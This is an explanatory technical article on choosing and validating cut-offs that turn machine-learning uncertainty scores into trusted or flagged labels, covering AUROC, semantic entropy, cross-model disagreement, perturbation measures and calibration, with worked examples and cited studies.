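# Setting and validating thresholds that turn model uncertainty scores into trust labels

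## How a score becomes a label

Many machine-learning systems produce an *uncertainty score* with each output, a number that is meant to be higher when the output is less reliable. For example, a language model that answers the same question five times and gives five different answers is probably guessing, and a program can turn that variation into a score. Someone then has to choose a *threshold*, or cut-off, at which an output is no longer good enough to use. The category an output receives based on that threshold is its *trust label*. The simplest scheme has two labels. Outputs labelled *trusted* go to the user unchanged, while those labelled *flagged* go to a reviewer, carry a warning or never reach the user.

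The idea is much older than language models. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1957 paper by Chow for the notion of a classifier that can refuse to classify. The field that grew out of it is called selective classification. Its papers mostly use *confidence* scores, where high is good, so their inequality signs have to be reversed for uncertainty scores.

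### Ten answers and one cut-off

Suppose a model answers ten questions and someone checks the answers. Three are wrong, with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Seven are correct, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The wrong answers tend to have higher scores, but one correct answer has a score of 0.7 and one wrong answer has a score of only 0.3.

A threshold of 0.55 flags the answers that scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Each of the ten answers then falls into one of four cells.

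| | Flagged | Trusted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2 (caught errors) | 1 (missed error) | 3 |
| Correct | 1 (false alarm) | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The rows give *sensitivity*, the share of wrong outputs that are flagged (here 2/3), and the *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs that are flagged (here 1/7). The columns give *flag precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong (also 2/3), and the *trusted error rate*, the share of trusted outputs that are wrong (also 1/7). *Coverage* is the share of all outputs that are trusted, here 7/10.

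The matching fractions in this example are a coincidence and can mislead. The false-alarm rate divides by the seven correct answers and the trusted error rate by the seven trusted answers, which are not the same seven answers. Someone with a single trusted answer needs the trusted error rate, which papers call selective risk. Traub and colleagues recommend it for that situation, such as telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They also define a "generalized risk", which divides the missed errors by all the answers. Here it is 1/10, which is the chance, before an answer is scored, that it will be wrong and nobody will catch it.

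Counting errors requires deciding which outputs are wrong, and that often takes judgement. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out that matching a model's answer to a reference word for word fails on paraphrases, while using a second language model as judge introduces that model's biases. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) counts a brain tumour outline as an error when its overlap with the reference falls below a cut-off, and repeats the analysis with cut-offs of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80.

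### Moving the cut-off

Nothing about 0.55 is special. The same ten answers give the following at other settings.

| Flag above | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flag precision | Coverage | Trusted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0/3 | 0/7 | none flagged | 10/10 | 3/10 |
| 0.80 | 1/3 | 0/7 | 1/1 | 9/10 | 2/9 |
| 0.65 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 8/10 | 2/8 |
| 0.55 | 2/3 | 1/7 | 2/3 | 7/10 | 1/7 |
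| 0.45 | 2/3 | 2/7 | 2/4 | 6/10 | 1/6 |
| 0.35 | 2/3 | 3/7 | 2/5 | 5/10 | 1/5 |
| 0.25 | 3/3 | 3/7 | 3/6 | 4/10 | 0/4 |
| 0.15 | 3/3 | 5/7 | 3/8 | 2/10 | 0/2 |

Lowering the cut-off flags more outputs, which reduces coverage. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for any score, even a useless one.

The trusted error rate can rise as the cut-off becomes stricter. It falls to 1/7 at a cut-off of 0.55, then climbs back to 1/5 as the cut-off drops to 0.35, because the stricter rule excludes two more correct answers but keeps the missed error at 0.3. With thousands of outputs the rate changes more smoothly, but a batch of wrong answers with low uncertainty scores has the same effect. Generalized risk cannot rise as the cut-off drops, since its denominator never changes.

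At a threshold of 0.25, the trusted group no longer contains any errors. But it holds only four answers, far too few to infer anything about the next four, and reaching this threshold produced three false alarms.

Sun (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, calls one achievable pair of coverage and risk an *operating point*. Each row of the table is an operating point. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, tabulated the same spread for a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If doctors act on every predicted risk of 6% or more, they catch 98% of the cancers and act needlessly on 39% of the benign tumours. If they act only at 50% or more, they catch 76% and act needlessly on 10%. Wynants and colleagues rightly object to papers that report a model's sensitivity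 without its threshold, because sensitivity can take almost any value depending on the threshold chosen.

### One number for all the cut-offs

The *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve joins points plotted from each row of the table, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. If a score doesn't separate errors from correct answers, the curve lies near the diagonal, because any threshold flags about the same share of both. A perfect score gives a curve that rises straight up the left edge before turning right, because some threshold catches every error without flagging any correct answers.

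The area under this curve, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. It can also be computed without the curve, by counting pairs. Three wrong answers and seven correct ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 has a higher score than all seven correct ones, the one at 0.6 has a higher score than six (all but the one at 0.7), and the one at 0.3 has a higher score than four. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.81. Measuring the area under the plotted steps also gives 17/21.

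In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case is rated above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing all 2,958 pairs of normal and abnormal scans gives an AUROC of 0.893. Acting only on "definitely abnormal" ratings catches 33 of the 51 abnormal scans, with 2 false alarms among the 58 normal ones. Acting on "probably abnormal" as well catches 44, with 13 false alarms. The AUROC is the same under both policies, so it can't be used to choose between them.

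The toy example can make this sharper. Suppose a different score gave the wrong answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the correct ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.35, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its AUROC is also 17/21. But with this score a cut-off of 0.75 catches two errors with no false alarms, where the original score needed one false alarm to do the same. To catch all three errors the new score needs four false alarms and the original only three. Which is better depends on how many errors the user can live with. Even for a single score, reasonable rules disagree about where to cut. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Youden's index, which picks the cut-off with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate. On the original ten answers that is 0.25. Someone who simply wants the fewest wrongly labelled answers would take 0.55 or 0.80, which tie at two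 mistakes each. (Both rules smuggle in a view of what each mistake costs.)

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it also cannot show that a cut-off no longer suits them. Squaring all ten original scores preserves their order, so the AUROC is still 17/21, but only one answer, at 0.81, is now above 0.55. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that outlines objects in images and gives every pixel an uncertainty score. The paper tests the model on kinds of image that differ from its training data. On some of these datasets, the model can become uncertain about most of the picture. A measure that depends on a threshold is then low even where the predictions are accurate, while the AUROC stays above 0.7.

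Traub and colleagues note that the AUROC also does not account for how often the model is wrong. A model that errs three times in ten and one that errs three times in a thousand can have the same AUROC, but a flag from the second will usually be a false alarm.

It is still the standard way to compare scores before anyone has picked a cut-off, and 0.81 is a realistic value. Kang and colleagues compared sixteen scoring methods on two small language models from 2024. Semantic entropy, which measures how far a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.80 on one model and 0.81 on the other for trivia questions, but only 0.68 on both for long biographies. The weakest method on trivia scored 0.52, which is close to chance.

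### Which class is "positive"

Sensitivity, precision and the ROC curve all require one class to be labelled "positive", meaning the class to be detected. From here on, the positive class is always *wrong outputs*. This choice is common in work on language models, including *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark of automatic marking, but it is far from universal.

In medical papers the positive is usually the disease, as it is for Hanley and McNeil and in the ADNEX figures above. The two conventions conflict when a diagnostic model also has an uncertainty score. If the model classifies a healthy scan as cancerous with low uncertainty, a radiologist would call the result a false positive, but for the trust label it is a missed error, which is a false negative. One study of chest X-rays, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), gives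 the AUROC for telling failures from correct decisions its own subscript. In other papers the reader has to infer what "positive" means. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, the formula for the share of items sent to human moderators counts the "negatives", so "positive" there must mean trusted.

Swapping whether correct answers or errors count as the positive class changes precision but not AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) showed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that AUROC stays the same provided the scores are flipped too, because correctly ordered pairs remain correctly ordered. Their recogniser of handwritten digits made errors on 1.69% of test images, and its confidence had an AUROC of 97%. The area under the *precision-recall* curve, which plots precision against sensitivity, was 100% with correct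 answers as the positive class and 48% with errors as the positive class. The 48% is arguably more impressive, since random flagging would have scored 1.7% with errors as the positive class and 98% with correct answers.

### What happens to a flagged output

The same label can set off quite different events, and what a false alarm costs depends on which.

The system may **decline to answer**. The user then never sees the flagged output, so a false alarm in the toy example withholds a correct answer. A developer can get this behaviour by training the model to abstain or by comparing its score with a cut-off set outside the model. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares these approaches. Training fixes the coverage permanently, whereas a developer can change an outside cut-off at any time. On three models and three sets of factual questions, an outside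 cut-off combined with ordinary training for accuracy also had a mean error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three abstention-training methods at the same coverage. Using an adjustable cut-off therefore doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, at least on short factual questions.

A label can also determine whether **a person reviews the output**. *Pinocchio* (2026), which presents an uncertainty score for language models, describes a help desk with thousands of queries a day and few reviewers. It also describes software agents that need human approval for irreversible actions, such as sending emails or executing trades, unless confidence is high enough. In these cases, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time. At the help desk, staffing mostly determines the cut-off. If reviewers can read three answers in ten, the cut-off goes between the third and fourth highest scores. In *Deep Neural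 Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) treat this as one of two standard problems, where the aim is to minimise the error rate among trusted answers while keeping coverage, the share of answers trusted, above a set minimum. In the other, the aim is to maximise coverage while keeping the error rate below a set limit.

High accuracy can require reviewing most of the answers. In the toy example, if reviewers fix every flagged answer, they need to check three to get nine out of ten right and six to get all ten right. In *Pinocchio*'s tests, review guided by the score had to cover 79% of responses for the whole system to reach 95% accuracy.

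In the third use, **the reader sees a marking**, such as the coloured confidence bands on a predicted protein structure. All the output stays visible and nobody else checks it, so whether the label prevents mistakes depends on what the reader does with it.

Cutting the score into labels is hardest to defend in this last use. Wynants and colleagues give the example of a woman whose predicted risk of cancer is 30%. If the threshold is just above that, she is labelled "low-risk", although about 30 in 100 women with the same prediction have a malignant tumour. Telling her the predicted risk is more useful, as long as it is calibrated, meaning that predicted risks match observed rates. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergency medicine and other settings with no time to deliberate, where risk groups tied to a recommended action are easier to use.

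The other two uses need a cut-off because each involves choosing between two actions. An email goes out or it doesn't, and a reviewer opens a case or leaves it alone. Ties aside, any rule that never lets through a more doubtful output while holding back a less doubtful one is a cut-off, even if nobody wrote it down as one. Three possible actions need two cut-offs, and so on.

So the threshold depends on the action the label informs, and the risk of error need not jump at that score. An answer at 0.54 and one at 0.56 are about equally likely to be wrong, even if their labels differ. Doctors have long tended to overlook this. For decades, eligibility for a heart transplant has depended on whether a patient's peak oxygen uptake is below a set value, usually 14 ml/kg/min. In *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues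 (2014) collected 33 studies that had tested such a value. Eighteen found theirs statistically significant, but the values ranged from 10 to 18 and correlated strongly (0.86) with the average uptake of each study's patients.

Giannoni and colleagues simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15%, with no step. The usual analysis still found a "most significant" threshold every time, near the average of the sample. A team that searches a few thousand scored answers for a natural threshold will probably find one too, and it may well change when the next few thousand are added.

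## What entropy, disagreement and perturbation distance measure

Measuring error requires the right answer, so uncertainty scores instead measure something that tends to accompany error. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Disagreement measures how much several outputs for the same input differ, and perturbation distance measures how easily a change to the input alters the output. All three work best on unstable errors, and they may show no uncertainty when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

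### Entropy

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability *p* to every token in its vocabulary. *Token entropy* summarises how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p ln p

If one token has all the probability, the entropy H is 0. If two tokens each have half, H is ln 2, or about 0.693 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. Calculating H requires the full set of probabilities, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users of closed models may not have access to them.

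Token entropy also combines uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. Asked for the capital of France, a model might divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Its entropy is high even though all three give the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) uses this example to motivate *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different meanings.

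1. **Sample.** The program puts the same question to the model several times, ten in their main experiments, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
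3. **Compute the entropy.** The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and applies the formula above to the groups. If it has no access to probabilities, it uses the share of answers in each group instead. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and found that it performs about as well.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. The discrete semantic entropy is

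−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.898 nats.

Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum entropy, ln 10 (about 2.303). Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

The discrete version also allows few distinct cut-offs. Ten answers can be split into groups in 42 combinations of sizes, and three pairs of these have the same entropy (6-2-1-1 and 4-3-3 both give 1.089), which leaves 39 possible scores. The lowest are 0 when all ten answers agree, 0.325 for a 9-1 split and 0.500 for 8-2. Cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.30 therefore produce identical labels, and no cut-off can be stricter than requiring all ten answers to agree. Five samples give seven possible scores.

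Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all from 2023. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. To get enough errors, they withheld the passages that contained the answers. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state. These models are long out of date, so the 0.790 is a poor guide to how well the method works on current ones. The gap between the two kinds of entropy is better evidence, because it held across model families and sizes.

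Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect only *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned them from its training data.

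Semantic entropy can also be too high. One model correctly dated the launch of a television service to 1998, but some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. The program put these in separate groups, so the correct answer looked like a confabulation. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the groups can depend on the order in which the program processes the answers, and that a few mistaken judgements about meaning can distort the score. Their alternative lets each answer belong partly to several groups.

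For code, the usefulness of semantic entropy depends heavily on how programs are grouped. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on programming contest problems, grouping programs that produced identical outputs on a set of test inputs. Programs with higher semantic entropy tended to pass fewer hidden tests, and the correlation was fairly strong, between −0.60 and −0.74. For token-level entropy, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.27, so for some models the programs with higher entropy were slightly more likely to be correct. When a model trained to compare sentences did the grouping, filtering by semantic entropy was no better than picking at random, since a cut-off that let through 5% of the wrong programs also let through only about 5% of the correct ones.

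### Disagreement

Semantic entropy over repeated samples already measures disagreement. A simpler measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. But sampling is only one way to get several outputs for the same input, and the other ways vary more of the system.

| Source of the outputs | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Random choice of tokens | The model and the prompt |
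| Dropout passes | Which parts of the network are active | The training data and the learned weights |
| Ensemble of retrained networks | Starting weights | Usually the training data and design |
| Models from different developers | Data, design and training | Whatever sources and habits the developers share |

*Dropout* randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use it only in training, but leaving it on afterwards makes each pass give a slightly different output. Kang and colleagues describe both dropout passes and ensembles as approximations to the Bayesian ideal of averaging over every set of weights that is plausible given the data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* that both need too much computation and memory for many real-time uses.

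An error that comes from something in the right-hand column tends to appear in every output, so comparing the outputs won't expose it. This is why it matters whose disagreement a score measures. Kang and colleagues give the standard decomposition for an ensemble:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement between members

The disagreement term is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the choice of member. For example, if two classifiers choosing between A and B both assign 50% to each option, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 and so does each member, so the disagreement is 0. If one is certain of A and the other is certain of B, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 0.693, but each member's entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 0.693. A score computed from either classifier alone would indicate no uncertainty in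 the second case.

Repeated sampling has this problem. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On one of the tests, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate overall, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of the cases with the same level of agreement.

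The 48% figure for GPT-4.1 shouldn't be applied to newer models, because GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the participants didn't ask it to reason step by step. Ding also suspects that a few of the official answers are mistaken. In a separate comparison, step-by-step reasoning lowered the error rate among GPT-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. But in a small check on Claude Opus 4.7, with 48 questions and ten samples each, 36% of the high-agreement answers were still wrong.

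Drawing more samples would probably not help much. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined cases in Ding's GPT-4.1 data where the most common answer was wrong. They simulated how much the samples would agree if each were an independent draw from the answers the model tends to give to that question. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the real agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME, a mathematics contest with open answers. In five newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both tests. Most of the agreement therefore looks like a stable preference for a particular wrong answer, and a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely.

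Agreement is still informative on average, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.85 in the same study. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Tan and colleagues in which consistent errors were no less frequent in larger models. Consistency may even be a warning sign when comparing models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that, after controlling for benchmark performance, models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes.

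Comparing different models can catch some of these errors. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a similarity between pairs of answers, where 1 means the same meaning. They define

- own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers;
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of a set of models;
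- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − own variation.

If a model always gives the same answer, its own variation is 0. If that answer has an average similarity of only 0.3 to the other models' answers, the total uncertainty and the cross-model disagreement are both 0.7. Hamidieh and colleagues took two answers from each of five models, to match the compute needed for ten answers from one. Among the 5% of answers where the model's own variation was lowest, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than correct ones. The difference shrank as the model's own variation rose. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, which makes sense because two good summaries of an article can differ a lot. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly from 2024, which are small by current standards.

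Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in code. They had two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, each write six programs for each of a set of easy contest problems. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or six programs shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. When three programs came from each model, the figure dropped to 6%, because a group of five now required both models to make the same mistake.

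Their *ensemble semantic entropy* averages the models' distributions over groups before computing the entropy. If one model's three programs all behave the same way and the other model's three all behave a different way, each model alone scores 0 but the pair scores 0.693. At a threshold that flagged 95% of the wrong programs, pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B lowered the false-alarm rate from 60% to 28%, and pairing the larger Qwen3-Coder-30B with Qwen3-8B lowered it from 82% to 51%. Some of this reduction may come from the second model changing which program the system selects, rather than from the score. The benefit varied with the pairing. For gpt-oss-120B, one of the strongest models tested, adding a smaller model from the same family left the score's correlation with correctness at about −0.675.

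A second model helps catch consistent errors only if it doesn't share them, and models often do. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14. Unrelated errors would have matched about 38% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 out of 12, too few to rule out coincidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a much larger study by Kim and colleagues, covering more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If a strong model is paired with a weak one, the weak model will disagree with many correct answers, and each disagreement can become a false alarm.

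### Perturbation distance

Comparing samples drawn from an unchanged question can miss a dependence on irrelevant details. Ding gave GPT-4.1 48 GPQA questions with the answer options in three orders, drawing 50 samples each time. The model's majority choice had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of the questions. Samples can therefore agree on an answer partly because of its position among the options.

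Perturbation scores measure how a network's output responds to deliberate changes in its input or internal activations. The term covers two different quantities. An *output shift* is how far the output moves after a small change of fixed size, and a large shift suggests an unreliable output. A *flip distance* is the size of the smallest change that alters the output. A small flip distance suggests an unreliable output, so the distance's sign has to be reversed before it can be used as an uncertainty score.

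*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) defines the output shift for image classifiers. Write z(x) for the list of scores the network gives to the possible classes for an image x, and x′ for a slightly altered version of the image. Then

output shift = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖,

the ordinary length of the difference between the two lists. A program can apply several alterations and also record the *flip rate*, which is the share of them that change the predicted class.

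With language models, the alteration is usually a change of wording. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) has ChatGPT write nine paraphrases of every question and derives its score from all ten versions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) removes or replaces individual keywords and records how much and in which direction the model's preference between answers shifts. It also describes a method by Luo and colleagues that adds noise to the prompt and looks for changes in the network's internal representations, which can be measured before the model gives its final answer.

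For the flip distance, one searches over all possible changes δ:

flip distance = smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different output from x.

The two quantities are connected through the *margin* γ, the gap between the highest class score and the runner-up. For the prediction to flip, the leading score has to fall or a rival has to rise, and together these movements must close the gap. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* proves that this requires an output shift of at least γ/√2. Suppose, then, that the scores can never move by more than L for each unit of change in the input. It follows that

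flip distance ≥ γ / (√2 L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 1, no input change smaller than 1.41 can flip the prediction. If L is 10, that limit falls to 0.14. A wide margin therefore doesn't guarantee a stable output, because the network may respond steeply to its input. *LAMP* (2025) found signs of this in GPT-4.1-mini. The model's less confident classifications were easier to change, but some of its confident positive ones were also sensitive to small input changes.

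A similar rule holds for a single token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that the most likely token can change only if the probability that moves between tokens is at least half the gap between the top two. If the leading token has 50% and the next has 30%, at least 10 percentage points must move. The analysis covers changes to a network's weights and activations, so it applies when developers alter the weights to make a model cheaper to run, as they routinely do.

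For whole answers, the exact flip distance can't be computed in practice. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines the boundary at which a language model switches from one complete answer to another, and computing it means comparing every pair of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of ten tokens, there are about 5 × 10⁹³ pairs. Evaluators therefore test a limited set of edits. If a two-word edit changes the answer, the flip distance is at most two words, but when no edit in the set changes it, a shorter untried edit may still do so.

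In at least one setting, perturbation seems to add little to the model's own probabilities. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models, including small open ones such as Gemma-3-4B, on French test questions with small surface edits. In all six, flips were most common in the quarter of predictions with the smallest gap between the top two answers. A developer with access to that gap could have predicted many of the flips without running any edits. Perturbation is more attractive when the probabilities are unavailable, or when the concern is a specific irrelevant feature such as the order of the options.

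Stability across edits is also easy to confuse with correctness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on current models, using 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four, and each family tests the same skill with different names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four questions in a family right, on four tries each, averaged 85.8%.

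These results indicate which errors an uncertainty score could catch, but they are not such a score because they depend on an answer key. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had few intermittent errors. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. At low reasoning effort, it still got 97.9% right at least once, but only 90.7% right all four times. Extra reasoning removed most of the intermittent errors and left the persistent ones.

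That is a problem for any score based on repeated sampling, since such scores are good at flagging intermittent errors. They can still flag some errors that occur on every try. A model that always miscounts the mugs may give a different wrong number each time, and the entropy of its answers would then be high. The proportions also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so both the error rates and the mix of errors may differ in ordinary use.

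Editing the question looks more promising than repeating it. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions, so a small edit usually turned a failure into a success. Using this without an answer key requires edits that leave the right answer unchanged. If the right answer changes, the output should change too, and a program cannot tell a corrected error from an appropriate change. Comparing answers across models would have missed some of the failures, depending on how often the wrong answers matched. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question.

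Some answers are wrong because they stay the same when the question changes. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, ignoring a detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. Such an answer would probably get a perturbation score that indicates high reliability, since the model gives the same answer after small edits to the puzzle.

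### Stated confidence

The score that takes the least compute comes from prompting the model for a confidence percentage or a judgement of whether its own answer is true. Ding compared both with self-agreement for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. Self-agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, the stated percentage 0.21 and the true-or-false judgement 0.19, but the sample was too small to establish a difference between them. On AIME, the model produced a usable percentage for only 3 of 50 problems. Those three averaged 92%, although most of the model's answers on the test were wrong. In older experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the true-or-false judgement had an AUROC of 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy.

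Newer models differ in how readily they express doubt. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to look for hedging in failed answers and found it in 39% of those from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order. Nobody checked the correct answers for hedging, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often whether they are right or wrong.

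### What no threshold can separate

A threshold uses only the score, so a correct answer and a wrong answer with the same score get the same label wherever the cut-off is set.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. On 60 of the questions, all ten of its samples agree, and 6 of those 60 answers are wrong. The strictest cut-off that still trusts any answers trusts all 60, so the trusted error rate is 10% and sensitivity, the share of wrong answers flagged, is 14/20. A lower cut-off would flag every answer, and a higher one would trust more answers without removing any of the 6 errors.

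Removing the 6 wrong answers requires a second score that differs between them and the 54 correct ones. Suppose another model disagrees with 4 of the wrong answers and 5 of the correct ones. Flagging those nine leaves 51 trusted answers, of which 2 are wrong. The error rate among trusted answers falls to about 4%, but there are five more false alarms. On the 2 remaining errors, both models are consistent and agree with each other, just as they do on the 49 remaining correct answers.

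## The error rate a label promises

In the last example, the trusted group held 51 answers, 2 of which were wrong. A developer could therefore claim that about 4% of trusted answers are wrong, and anyone could check this by marking new answers. *Calibration* is the agreement between the error rate stated for a score or label and the error rate observed.

*CALIBER* (2026), a paper on language models' stated confidence, gives the usual definition of a calibrated score, which is that a share p of all predictions with confidence p should be correct. For a score that measures the risk of error, one in ten outputs with a score of 10% should be wrong.

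A label has to meet a weaker condition, because its error rate only has to match the average over all the outputs that share it. Suppose a calibrated score gives 60 answers a 1% risk of error, 30 answers a 5% risk and 10 answers a 10% risk. A cut-off just above 10% trusts all 100, and about 3.1 of them will be wrong (0.6 + 1.5 + 1.0). So trusting answers with a risk of up to 10% does not mean that 10% of trusted answers will be wrong. The 3.1% average also understates the risk for anyone who receives one of the ten riskiest answers, which are about three times as likely to be wrong.

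### Calibration and ranking can come apart

If a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and every answer has a risk score of 20%, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Every pair of answers ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any cut-off either labels all the answers trusted or flags them all.

If every correct answer has a score of 0.60 and every wrong answer 0.61, the AUROC is 1, and a cut-off of 0.605 flags all 20 errors and no correct answers. But the scores are badly wrong as probabilities of error, since the answers with a stated risk of 60% are all correct.

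Improving calibration can even make ranking worse. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) examined training techniques such as label smoothing, which hold down a model's confidence on every example. These techniques reduced overconfidence, but they also made the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap more, so errors were harder to pick out. The paper also found that calibration and ranking can improve together.

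### From a raw score to an error rate

Many raw scores aren't probabilities. A reader can't tell from a semantic entropy of 0.898 nats how often such answers are wrong. Scores that look like probabilities can still be far from the model's actual accuracy. *MSQA* (2026) put culturally specific questions to recent language models and found that most were right only 20–50% of the time even when they reported more than 90% confidence.

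The remedy is *recalibration*. Someone marks a calibration set of outputs and fits a function that turns each raw score into an observed error rate. This set usually contains hundreds to a few thousand examples, according to *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024). Its limited size is one reason the functions tend to be simple. The table shows three of them applied to an invented set of 1,000 answers.

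| Raw score | Answers | Wrong | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Logistic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 250 | 20 | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 120 | 18 | 15% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.8–1 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 45% |

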